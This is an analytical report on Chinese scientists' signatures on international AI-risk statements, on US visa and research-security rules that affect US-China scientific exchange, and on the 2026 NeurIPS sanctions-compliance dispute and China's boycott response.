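Chinese scientists have signed at least nine prominent international statements on AI risk since 2023. The table groups signatories by their main employer in China when they signed. Names for the first three IDAIS meetings come from the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page of FAR.AI, a research non-profit. The Shanghai names come from an unofficial copy of the IDAIS website, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

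The table may be missing some Chinese signatories of three texts, because for these it lists only people named in other sources. The three are the pause letter (MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026)), the superintelligence statement (Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*) and the London statement (Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026)).

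| Text | Demand | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS): Zeng Yi |
| Extinction-risk statement, May 2023 | The world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Tsinghua: Ya-Qin Zhang, Xianyuan Zhan. CAS: Zeng Yi. Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute: Jianyi Zhang |
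| IDAIS-Oxford, October 2023 | Governments should set red lines that trigger immediate shutdown; developers should spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | Tsinghua: Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang. CAS: Zeng Yi. BAAI: Zhang HongJiang |
| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | Nobody should develop AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks | Tsinghua: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan. CAS: Zeng Yi. BAAI: Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun, Wang Zhongyuan. Peking University: Yang Yaodong. Zhipu AI: Zhang Peng. ByteDance: Li Hang. RealAI: Tian Tian. AsiaInfo: Tian Suning. No affiliation given: Fu Ying |
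| IDAIS-Venice, September 2024 | States should make emergency agreements; developers should give safety guarantees; funders should pay for research on verification | Tsinghua: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, He Tianxing. CAS: Zeng Yi. BAAI: Zhang HongJiang, Wang Zhongyuan. Peking University: Yang Yaodong. Shanghai AI Laboratory: Lu Chaochao, Yang Chao. Zhipu AI: Tang Jie. No affiliation given: Fu Ying |
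| IDAIS-Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should test and monitor advanced models and make them safe by design; states should agree on verifiable red lines | Tsinghua: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Xu Wei, He Tianxing. Shanghai AI Laboratory: Lu Chaochao, Fu Jie. CAICT: Wei Kai, Hu Naying. Fudan: Gao Qiqi, Pan Xudong. Stepfun: Zhu Yibo. RealAI: Tian Tian. Concordia AI: Brian Tse. No affiliation given: Fu Ying |
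| Red-lines call, September 2025 | Governments should agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | Tsinghua: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Xianyuan Zhan, Liang Zheng. Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance: Zeng Yi. BAAI: Huang Tiejun. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI): Tang Jie. Concordia AI: Brian Tse |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Tsinghua: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |
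| IDAIS-London, April 2026 | States should recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing them | Tsinghua: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang |

The extinction-risk statement is the easiest of these to defend because its single sentence names no country, company or remedy. A critic can only object to taking the risk seriously. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) leaves out Jianyi Zhang, the fourth Chinese name on the Center for AI Safety's list.

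The pause letter, published two months earlier in March 2023, made a far more provocative demand. But no Chinese laboratory had a model as strong as GPT-4 at the time, so the pause would have stopped American companies first. An official could have called Zeng Yi naive for signing it, but could hardly have accused him of helping the United States stay ahead.

That defence was much weaker by the time of the superintelligence statement. Chinese companies were now close enough to the frontier for a ban to affect them too. The statement, from the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", with no exception for countries that are catching up and no role for the UN. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* reports that its signatories include Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's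 chief strategist. Yao and Zhang signed the statement anyway, and about six months later they signed another in London with their university's public approval.

The IDAIS statements are longer and contain more that somebody could object to. The Venice text, which Noema published as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, suggests making market access conditional on compliance with global standards. A government could use such a rule to shut out Chinese models, so on its own the proposal might look like the technology barriers that Beijing opposes. The wording makes it more acceptable. The standards are "global", and developers have to prove their systems safe to "domestic authorities", so a Chinese company would answer to Chinese regulators. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, signed the statement and must have known how officials in Beijing would read it.

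The London statement does more to avoid any quarrel between the two governments. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), printed it in full in Chinese and English. The statement describes a threat from "non-state actors", from terrorist groups to lone individuals, and says the United States and China have "a particular responsibility" to cooperate against them. It does not accuse any state of hacking or mention chips. It refers to "jurisdictions" with important AI industries, which avoids the question of what counts as a country.

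The London text is, however, hard to reconcile with China's official position on open-source AI. Both the 2023 initiative and Xi's speech promote open-source AI, and Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks Beijing sees a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese open models. The London text says governments and developers should sometimes delay the release of dangerous models, and that this is "particularly important" for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall them. It also never mentions the UN or equal rights to develop AI. Yao and Zhang still signed it, and AIR published it in full. This is good evidence that senior scientists do not have to match the official position point by point, and that phrases about the UN give signatories useful political protection but are not a condition of signing.

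Chinese signatories are also responsible for a translation. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and ability to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. These look like slips rather than political compromises. On a more sensitive point, such as the name of a territory, a similar slip could embarrass a Chinese signatory who had checked only the English.

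### Why is a name missing?

A Chinese scientist's name may be missing from a joint statement because the scientist disagreed with the text or was never asked to sign it, so its absence alone doesn't show political pressure. IDAIS meetings are small, and most Chinese AI researchers probably never had the chance to sign.

Zeng Yi signed the first three IDAIS statements but is not on the Shanghai list. Two months later he signed the red-lines call, which makes a similar demand, and gave the campaign a quotation to publish. Neither fear nor disagreement explains his absence from the Shanghai list very well, and he may have just missed the meeting. The same applies to BAAI, since none of its leaders signed in Shanghai but the academy and its chairman both supported the red-lines call that September.

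Zhou Bowen's absence from the list of signatories is harder to explain. He attended the Shanghai meeting, his laboratory helped to host it, and two of the laboratory's researchers signed the statement. He must have known about the text, and it would be odd for him to help host a meeting whose conclusions he rejected. There is no general rule against directors signing, since BAAI's director signed in Beijing and Venice and the head of CAICT's AI institute signed in Shanghai. But Zhou may have thought that his signature would commit the whole laboratory. The unofficial copy of the list may also have left him out by mistake.

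Zhou does sit on the steering committee for the 2026 Singapore Consensus, along with Yao, Xue and Zhang. The Singapore AI Safety Institute notes that members serve in their individual capacities. The Consensus sets research priorities and does not call for government bans, which may make it easier for the head of a state-backed laboratory to support.

When a company does not sign a joint statement, business reasons are often a better explanation than politics. Z.ai supported the red-lines call as an organisation, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not either, and pressure from the Communist Party would not explain their absence.

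The Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists dozens of employees of Google and the leading American laboratories among its initial signatories, but nobody who gives Alibaba or DeepSeek as an employer. Chinese engineers may be more afraid to sign, or they may never have heard of the campaign, which two organisations in Europe run largely in English. The list doesn't show which explanation is right.

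Many Chinese scientists may also disagree with the statements. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public remarks by leading figures in both countries and attributed worries about existential risk to an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars. They were looking for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't measure how large the minority is. But if most Chinese AI researchers think human extinction from AI is far-fetched, most would decline to sign a statement about it even if signing carried no political risk.

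A missing name is therefore weak evidence of political pressure unless the person attended the meeting or was invited, has supported similar ideas elsewhere, and has no obvious commercial reason not to sign. Zhou comes closest to meeting these conditions, but even in his case pressure is only one possible explanation.

### The International AI Safety Report

Zeng Yi signed the pause letter in a personal capacity, but he advised on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as the Chinese government's nominee. The nominees on its expert panel gave "technical feedback only", and neither the report nor the panel endorses any policy. Zeng could correct a claim about Chinese models without taking responsibility for a policy recommendation about them.

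Nomination also protects a scientist at home. Nobody can easily accuse Zeng of unauthorised dealings with foreigners when his own government put him forward. But he has less freedom to improvise, because the chair and the other panel members may hear a personal opinion as a message from Beijing. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who were senior advisers without a government nomination, have less protection but more freedom to improvise.

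Outsiders may miss these distinctions. The report's online listing names Yao, Zhang and Zeng in one long line of authors, without showing who wrote the text and who only commented on it. Campaigners can also use the report for purposes its advisers never endorsed. The red-lines campaign, for instance, cites it for recognising red lines as "an emerging governance concept".

The Chinese state does not seem embarrassed by the connection. The state-run China Daily covered the report, quoted its lead writer, Stephen Clare, on the need for a shared evidence base, and noted that China had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

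### What happened to those who signed?

The best-known signatories have done well since signing. Zeng signed both the pause letter and the extinction-risk statement by the end of May 2023. The government later nominated him to the report's panel, and he now leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan all signed the Beijing and Venice statements in 2024. They later took leading roles in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

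Carnegie traces the association to these same people's years of work to influence Chinese AI policy, so it doesn't show that signing helped them. Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Xue advises the State Council. They could probably sign safely because they were already trusted, and they also knew better than most what the government would tolerate.

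The setting must also have helped. The signatories presented the Beijing and Shanghai statements to senior Chinese officials in person, and the organisers say the officials in Beijing responded enthusiastically. A *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the scientists in Shanghai signed on the sidelines of the government's own World AI Conference. Signing at a meeting that officials have welcomed is much less risky than signing an American petition alone.

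Less senior signatories are a better test, and one case is encouraging. Xianyuan Zhan signed the extinction-risk statement in 2023 as an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The red-lines call lists him in 2025 as an associate professor, so his first signature did not prevent a promotion or deter him from signing again. But Tsinghua's most famous computer scientist, Andrew Yao, helped to found IDAIS. A young researcher at a provincial university without such a colleague might get a very different response from the department's Party secretary. If that response were a quiet warning or a delayed promotion, it would not appear in any list of signatories.

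## What do US visa and research-security rules add?

A Chinese scientist who has all the necessary approvals at home still needs an American visa to speak in the United States. The American colleague who invited them must follow separate research-security rules, which are meant to stop foreign governments from benefiting improperly from American research. Most of these rules concern money, joint research and long stays, and very few concern conversation. But the penalties are heavy and the rules keep changing, so people in both countries avoid contacts that are still legal.

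### A visa for the Chinese professor

Suppose an American university invites the Nankai computer science professor to give a talk on AI safety. For a visit of a few days, the professor would normally apply for a B-1 business visitor visa, which covers academic conferences. For a research stay of several months, the host would usually sponsor a J exchange visitor visa. The visa type matters because the main US restriction on Chinese researchers applies only to J visas and F student visas.

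President Trump's *Proclamation 10043* (2020) suspends entry for Chinese citizens who want to study or do research above undergraduate level if they have ties to an entity in China that "implements or supports" the country's "military-civil fusion strategy". The proclamation defines this strategy as Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technology, especially critical and emerging technology, and use it to strengthen the armed forces. The suspension covers applicants who currently receive funding from such an entity or have ever worked, studied or done research there, so a professor who took a degree at a military-linked university twenty years ago could be barred.

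The proclamation does not name the entities and leaves the Secretary of State to identify the people it covers, so the professor cannot look up whether Nankai counts. Law and Border, an American immigration law firm, calls the proclamation vague and overly broad.

Under the proclamation, the government can still admit people whose field would not contribute to military-civil fusion, or whose entry is in the national interest. The proclamation also exempts travel that the United States must allow under its agreement with the United Nations. A Chinese member of the UN's scientific panel on AI should therefore be able to attend a panel meeting in New York, even if they could not get a visa for a research post at a university there.

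The proclamation also told the State Department to consider revoking visas it had already issued. By 8 September 2020 the department had revoked more than 1,000, according to a statement carried by The Express Tribune. The statement described the people affected as "a small subset" of Chinese students and researchers. The Biden administration kept enforcing the proclamation. It has no expiry date, and neither Joe Biden nor Trump has ended it.

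The proclamation does not cover a professor who travels on a B-1 visa to give a short talk, but the professor may still face extra security checks, known as administrative processing, which have no fixed deadline. Law and Border reports a spike in these checks, but there seems to be no public count of how many AI researchers have missed a meeting because of them.

### Visa policy since 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or in critical fields. Two weeks later, after trade talks with China, Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000. None of these statements changed Proclamation 10043, but a student choosing a doctoral programme that summer would have struggled to know which to believe.

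Other measures affected students of all nationalities. AAU, the association of leading American research universities, reports that by 10 April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security had terminated more than 4,736 records in the database that tracks foreign students. Judges issued dozens of restraining orders, and the government restored thousands of records. In August the State Department said it had revoked 6,000 student visas since the start of the year for overstays or alleged violations of the law. These totals do not show how many of the students were Chinese or worked on AI.

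A more recent rule would give F and J visa holders a fixed period of stay, after which they would have to apply for an extension. A federal judge paused it on 14 September 2026, according to the University at Buffalo's *Fixed Admission Rule Temporary Pause*.

This uncertainty also affects meetings outside the United States. A Chinese doctoral student at an American university who flies to a two-day workshop in Singapore may need a new visa to return. If officials delay or refuse it, the student could lose months of work, so staying on campus is safer even though nobody has forbidden the trip.

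### The China Initiative and its successors

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter alleged Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft. It ended the programme in 2022 after critics said it disproportionately targeted Chinese scholars and Asian-American researchers (Seth, 2026, *‘China Initiative 2.0’*).

In several of the best-known academic cases under the US Justice Department's China Initiative, prosecutors accused scientists of hiding ties to China but not of passing it secrets. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of lying to investigators about his part in a Chinese talent recruitment programme and of hiding the income. Prosecutors also accused Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of concealing Chinese ties in a grant application, but dropped the case in January 2022, a year after his arrest. Anming Hu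 of the University of Tennessee went to trial on similar accusations, and a judge acquitted him. Although Chen and Hu won, other scientists learned from their cases that a dispute about a form could lead to an arrest.

Some politicians want the programme back. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar one under another name, but it did not become law.

Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who defended Chen, believes a "China Initiative 2.0" is already under way. He told an online panel in June 2026 that he was seeing a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers with links to China. Officers had searched the homes of some of his clients and stopped other clients at the border. Most of the investigations had not led to charges. Fisher gave no figures, and as a defence lawyer he mainly meets people who are already in trouble. But investigations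 that end without charges leave no court record, so lawyers like him are one of the few sources on the subject.

### Which Chinese partners are off limits?

Since the China Initiative ended, the US government has relied more on its control of research money. The most important agencies here are the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities.

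The Department of War keeps the Section 1286 list of foreign research institutions that it considers a threat to national security. The latest edition, *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, came out in July 2026. It names 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). The new names include Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. Frontado (2026) notes in *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China’s top civilian universities* that these additions extend the list beyond institutions with military links.

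Several institutions on the list take part in international work on AI risk. Fudan employs two of the scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. Tsinghua's CISS has held an unofficial dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. The list also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and ten of its affiliates, but not its Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi has worked. It is unclear whether the academy's listing covers all its other institutes.

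The list does not include Tsinghua University as a whole, Peking University, Nankai, BAAI or Shanghai AI Laboratory. An American scientist may therefore need legal advice about a project with CISS, but not about the same project with Tsinghua's computer science department.

From the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the Department of War may not fund basic research that involves collaborating with an institution on the list or using its equipment. The department also warns that working with someone from such an institution is a "compliance risk" that may affect eligibility for federal funding. Officials can still grant waivers case by case, according to the American Institute of Physics.

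The department has also widened its checks on researchers who apply for its funding. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* reports that the department's reviewers now consult 13 federal lists, up from four in 2025.

NSF announced a similar ban on 8 July 2026 in a letter to universities, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. It had previously decided on such collaborations case by case, according to Quaggin (2026), *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. The new policy relies on 12 lists of restricted entities. Leading researchers on an NSF project may not collaborate on the project with any listed institution or its employees. They also may not hold a post at a listed institution or accept research support from one while the grant lasts, as Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent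 to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists* explains.

NSF planned to start the policy on 1 October 2026. Researchers and their universities would have to certify compliance when they apply for a grant, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF Policy Restricting Collaborations with Certain Foreign Entities*. A false certification could be expensive because the government can sue under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding it, the law firm Steptoe warns in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*. Rochester also tells its scientists to consider former colleagues, since they could not continue NSF-funded work with a doctoral student who graduates and takes a job at Fudan.

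Two of the most important Chinese universities for AI remain outside the ban. Science magazine therefore overstated its reach in AI when it reported that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, in a passage quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. On 14 July DXY, a Chinese medical news site, could not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang University listed under their own names. Nine days later, two of the five were on the Section 1286 list. A collaboration that is legal when two scientists plan it can therefore be banned before they start. The University of California, San Francisco, warns its staff in *DoD Research Security Requirements* not to rely on previously downloaded copies of the list.

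In August 2026 the Department of War ordered 30 American institutions to audit their ties with organisations on the Section 1286 list and report by the end of the month. To stay eligible for federal research funding, they also had to end "problematic partnerships". According to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026), they had two weeks. That leaves a compliance office little time to distinguish a weapons project from a workshop on AI evaluation.

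### The American professor goes to Beijing

Suppose a professor at the University at Albany, part of New York's state university system, has an NSF grant to study how language models fail. A Tsinghua institute invites the professor to a closed two-day workshop on AI risk in Beijing and offers to pay for the flight. No federal rule bars the professor from accepting, but the university will ask about the trip.

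The first is who hosts the workshop. If CISS is a co-organiser, the professor needs to keep the grant and the research it funds out of the workshop. A discussion of AI risk is not obviously "research in collaboration", but a joint paper on testing methods would be.

Federally funded researchers must disclose their foreign appointments and research support. If the hosts offered the professor a visiting professorship, the professor would have to disclose it, and under NSF's policy could not accept it from an institution on the lists. A plane ticket is a much smaller matter, but a careful professor would ask the university before accepting it.

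A New York policy, described in the University at Albany's *Interacting with Foreign Government Representatives*, requires the university's staff to get approval before any engagement with Chinese government officials or political representatives, including phone and video calls. Within three business days, Albany either approves the meeting or refers it to the state university system for another review. But the organisers of a track 1.5 meeting may not know until the last minute which officials will come. The policy is also unclear on whether it covers a retired vice minister like Fu Ying.

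US export controls treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even when it happens inside the United States. This "deemed export" may require a licence. The rules exempt published information and basic research that scientists are free to publish. They also treat information as published if a speaker releases it without restriction at a conference open to the interested public.

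These exemptions make American law clearer than Chinese law about what a speaker may say. But a closed workshop is not open to the public, so saying something there does not count as publishing it. The Albany professor can safely discuss the results of ordinary university research, but not a company's controlled technical data learned through consulting.

| What the professor might do in Beijing | Position under US rules |
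|---|---|
| Share controlled technology | Forbidden without any licence the rules require |
| Use the NSF grant for research with Fudan | Forbidden under NSF's policy |
| Accept a visiting post at a university on none of the lists | Allowed, but the professor must disclose it |
| Meet a Chinese official | Allowed after New York's review |
| Present a published paper | Lawful, but some scientists avoid it |
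| Sign a joint statement with a Fudan professor | Lawful, but may attract questions |

### Proposals to cover conferences

Congress came close to adopting a much stricter rule in 2025. The SAFE Research Act, which the House included in its version of the annual defence bill, would have barred all federal research agencies from supporting scientists who collaborate with "foreign adversaries". The act counted taking part in conferences as collaboration and covered the previous five years, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025). A scientist could therefore have lost funding for attending a workshop years before the law existed.

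AAU objected that scientists would have to report conferences, personal travel and gifts of any value, and that it was unclear how the government would use the information. More than 750 scholars signed a letter to Congress against the proposal, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025). Congress removed the proposal in December 2025.

A newer U.S. House bill and its Senate companion would bar all federally funded research collaboration with institutions on US restricted lists and with people associated with those institutions. The House bill counts visiting appointments and joint supervision of students as collaboration. It also lets the head of each funding agency add other arrangements, which could include workshops. Neither bill is law.

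Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, also wants a longer Section 1286 list. In October 2026 he asked the Department of War to add 58 universities, 62 laboratories and 14 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Calls for Pentagon to Update Its List of PLA-Linked Institutions* (2026). He also asked the department to bar anyone funded by the China Scholarship Council, a state body that pays for study abroad, from research the department funds.

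Florida passed a law restricting its universities' grants from and partnerships with seven "countries of concern", including China. Universities did not know whether the law covered Chinese graduate students, so they held back offers until they could find out, according to ChinaFile's *New Security Measures Curtailing the Study of China Alarm Educators* (2024).

### How much do scientists hold back?

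Surveys from the last years of the China Initiative found widespread fear among researchers of Chinese origin. For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China. Among those who had won federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

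In an earlier survey, from the summer of 2021, Jenny Lee and Xiaojie Li of the University of Arizona questioned nearly 2,000 scientists at leading American research universities. They worked with the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. About half of the scientists of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety about US government surveillance, compared with 12 per cent of the others. General distrust of government cannot easily explain a gap that large.

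Answering was voluntary in both surveys, so frightened scientists may have been more likely to reply. Neither survey included questions about AI forums, and both are too old to measure the effect of the 2026 funding bans.

The more recent evidence comes from interviews. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China in April 2026 that "the chilling effect is real" and that people worry about whether to even give a talk at a Chinese university. Ren had seen very few collaborations between the two countries, if any. Another computer science professor, at a top public university, is very careful with Chinese colleagues for fear of drawing scrutiny, even though the professor's research is all public. The professor said that "everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side".

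These are two people's impressions, but they fit the incentives, since an American compliance officer has much the same reasons to be cautious as a department head at Nankai.

The same professor finds it very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Visa policy may be one reason, but China's AI laboratories also offer ambitious graduates good careers.

Some young Americans also avoid studying in China because they fear it could hurt their chances of getting a security clearance later, students and educators told The Star (*Will China travel hurt US students' careers?*, 2026). If that continues, fewer Americans working on AI policy will have lived in China or know Chinese scientists personally.

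### The security argument and its critics

The US government argues that China uses some researchers to collect technology for its armed forces. Proclamation 10043 calls them "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". Moolenaar's committee points to formal ties between Chinese universities and the state agency that oversees defence research. NSF considers its earlier policies inadequate for these risks, according to Steptoe. Members of both parties share the concern. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, told a House hearing that American research "cannot be weaponized by the People's Liberation Army", according to GovCIO Media's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*.

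There are real cases of improper transfer. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with controlled data from an Air Force drone project, and took some of the data on a lecture trip to China. A jury convicted him in 2008. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago on a student visa and secretly gathered information for Chinese intelligence on engineers and scientists it might recruit. He was convicted in 2022. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure.

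Roth's case is the most relevant to academic exchange because it involved students and a lecture trip, but existing export law was enough to convict him. Ding stole from a company, so limits on university partnerships would not have stopped him. None of the three cases involved a meeting on AI safety. They justify checking what people carry and which projects they join, but they give weaker support to a ban that applies equally to every Fudan employee.

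*正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that NSF is using the lists for a purpose they were never meant to serve. The Commerce Department's Entity List controls exports, the Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies concerns military procurement, and neither bans joint research. This criticism is fair for those two lists, but it leaves out the Section 1286 list, which Congress created to protect research. The commentary also predicts that American scientists will avoid Chinese partners who are on no list, and accounts from Ren and the anonymous professor suggest that some already do.

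The government could reply that a ban is easier to follow than case-by-case review, and that an institution cannot always know what its Chinese partner does for the military. These are reasonable arguments for banning joint work on chips or drones. They are much less convincing for AI safety research, because the United States may want Chinese developers to learn the results.

### When both sets of rules apply

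US and Chinese rules can compound each other. Nankai's rules bar staff from official travel to a country that has refused them a visa on a private application. Even a visa delay might trigger this bar, because consular officers often issue a formal refusal while they carry out extra checks, and Nankai's rules make no exception for a refusal that officials later reverse.

The delays also add up. The Nankai professor cannot apply for a visa until the university has approved the trip. If American checks then take longer than expected, the professor can postpone the trip only while the Chinese approval remains valid. After that, the professor has to start the whole application again.

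Each government's demand for information can also alarm the other. Nankai posts the American host's invitation and the professor's schedule on a website or noticeboard, where a congressional investigator might find evidence of a tie the American university had not reported. An American official worried about "non-traditional collectors" could see the department's interview with the returning professor as an intelligence debriefing. An American officer who questions a scientist at the airport about Chinese colleagues gives Beijing another reason to advise its AI experts to stay at home.

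If the meeting moves to Beijing, the Chinese participants don't need US visas, but the host has to follow China's rules on international conferences. The professor from Albany also needs permission before speaking to any Chinese official who comes to the opening dinner.

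## What did the NeurIPS sanctions dispute show?

Visa and research-security rules mostly affect people who travel to the United States or use its research money. US sanctions law can also affect Chinese scientists who do neither, because American organisations must obey it wherever they hold their events. The foundation that runs NeurIPS operates from San Diego, so it must follow that law even though it planned the 2026 conference for Sydney, with smaller sites in Atlanta and Paris. In March, its rules for authors seemed to exclude some of China's largest technology companies.

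Chinese researchers had a lot to lose. The conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). An analysis cited by The Wire China found that China overtook the United States in papers presented that year, and that Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. Companies also recruit there. KrASIA reported that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, sponsored the 2025 event and had a recruiting booth.

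### Five days in March

The NeurIPS foundation published its 2026 handbook on 23 March. NeurIPS had never before explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The foundation wrote that it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to anyone representing a sanctioned organisation. It linked to a search tool run by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions.

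That tool covers dozens of Chinese organisations. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the rule effectively banned Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The Wire China understood it to cover their collaborators too, so a university professor with one co-author at Huawei might have been barred from submitting.

On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a national society for computer scientists, asked Chinese researchers to stop working for NeurIPS and not to submit papers unless the rule changed. The Chinese societies for automation and for image and graphics also called for a boycott, according to *NeurIPS Reverses Policy Excluding US-Sanctioned Entities After Boycott Calls*.

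Two Tencent researchers immediately declined senior roles at the conference, according to a computer-generated summary that Caixin published with its article. People outside China objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore announced on 26 March that she would not review papers, although she had no connection to a listed institution or a sanctioned country (The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology*).

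CAST joined in on Friday 27 March. It withdrew travel funding and credit for papers, and accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange (Tang 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). The organisers soon reversed the rule, according to Reuters reporter Baptista. In its statement, NeurIPS (2026) said the link covered far more restrictions than the conference was legally required to follow. It blamed miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, and apologised.

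CAST may not have caused the reversal. The organisers had already posted a first, vague response the day before. They were also losing reviewers outside China, and a conference with more than 20,000 submissions depends on volunteers. If the link was an honest mistake, they might have corrected it after any serious complaint. There was a precedent, though, in 2019, when the American publisher IEEE backed down over a ban affecting Huawei researchers, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026).

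### What did US law require?

The organisers must comply with OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN list). The Treasury freezes the American assets of people and organisations on it, and Americans generally may not deal with them. OFAC's search tool also covers lists with much narrower effects. One of these bars Americans from trading shares in certain Chinese companies that the US government links to the military or to surveillance, but it does not stop anyone from reviewing papers by those companies' employees.

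The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars submissions only from those on the SDN list and from anyone the organisers reasonably believe represents or is affiliated with a listed party. NeurIPS will consider papers from organisations that are only on OFAC's other lists. The page, which was meant to correct a legal mistake, wrongly places OFAC in the State Department.

Press accounts differ on which companies were on which list. Caixin's computer-generated summary puts Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and SMIC on the SDN list. If that were right, all five companies would still have been banned after the correction, and the wider search tool would have made no difference to them. The conference's explanation makes more sense if these companies were on the narrower lists.

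It is less certain that the law forbids peer review even for those on the SDN list. NeurIPS counts reviewing, editing and publishing as prohibited services. But in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from countries under trade embargoes, such as Iran and Cuba. According to The Transmitter, this allowed IEEE's journals to continue reviewing and copy-editing such papers. The decision concerned whole countries rather than named individuals and organisations, so it does not prove NeurIPS wrong. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, suggested the organisers at least disclose whether they had asked OFAC for an exemption.

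Other American societies have deliberately adopted broad rules. The *Commerce Prohibition Policy for OFAC Sanctioned Countries* (2026) of AIST, a steel industry association, rules out business with anyone on the SDN list or "any other applicable" restricted-party list. A cautious lawyer may well prefer such wording. NeurIPS was unusual because the people it seemed to be turning away included many of its authors and reviewers.

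### How CAST put pressure on scientists without a ban

CAST announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would no longer accept applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It said it would spend the money on conferences in China, or on international ones that respect the rights of Chinese scholars. It also stopped accepting NeurIPS 2026 papers as "representative achievements", the selected works that scientists use to support applications for CAST-funded projects. CAST did not forbid anyone to submit a paper or travel to Sydney.

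CAST's statement was narrower than some press reports suggest. CAST said it still recognised the papers' academic influence, as long as the relevant Chinese societies evaluated them fairly, whereas The Star wrote that it would no longer recognise the papers at all. A professor with other research money could still pay for the trip, and CAST did not tell universities to ignore the papers when deciding on promotions.

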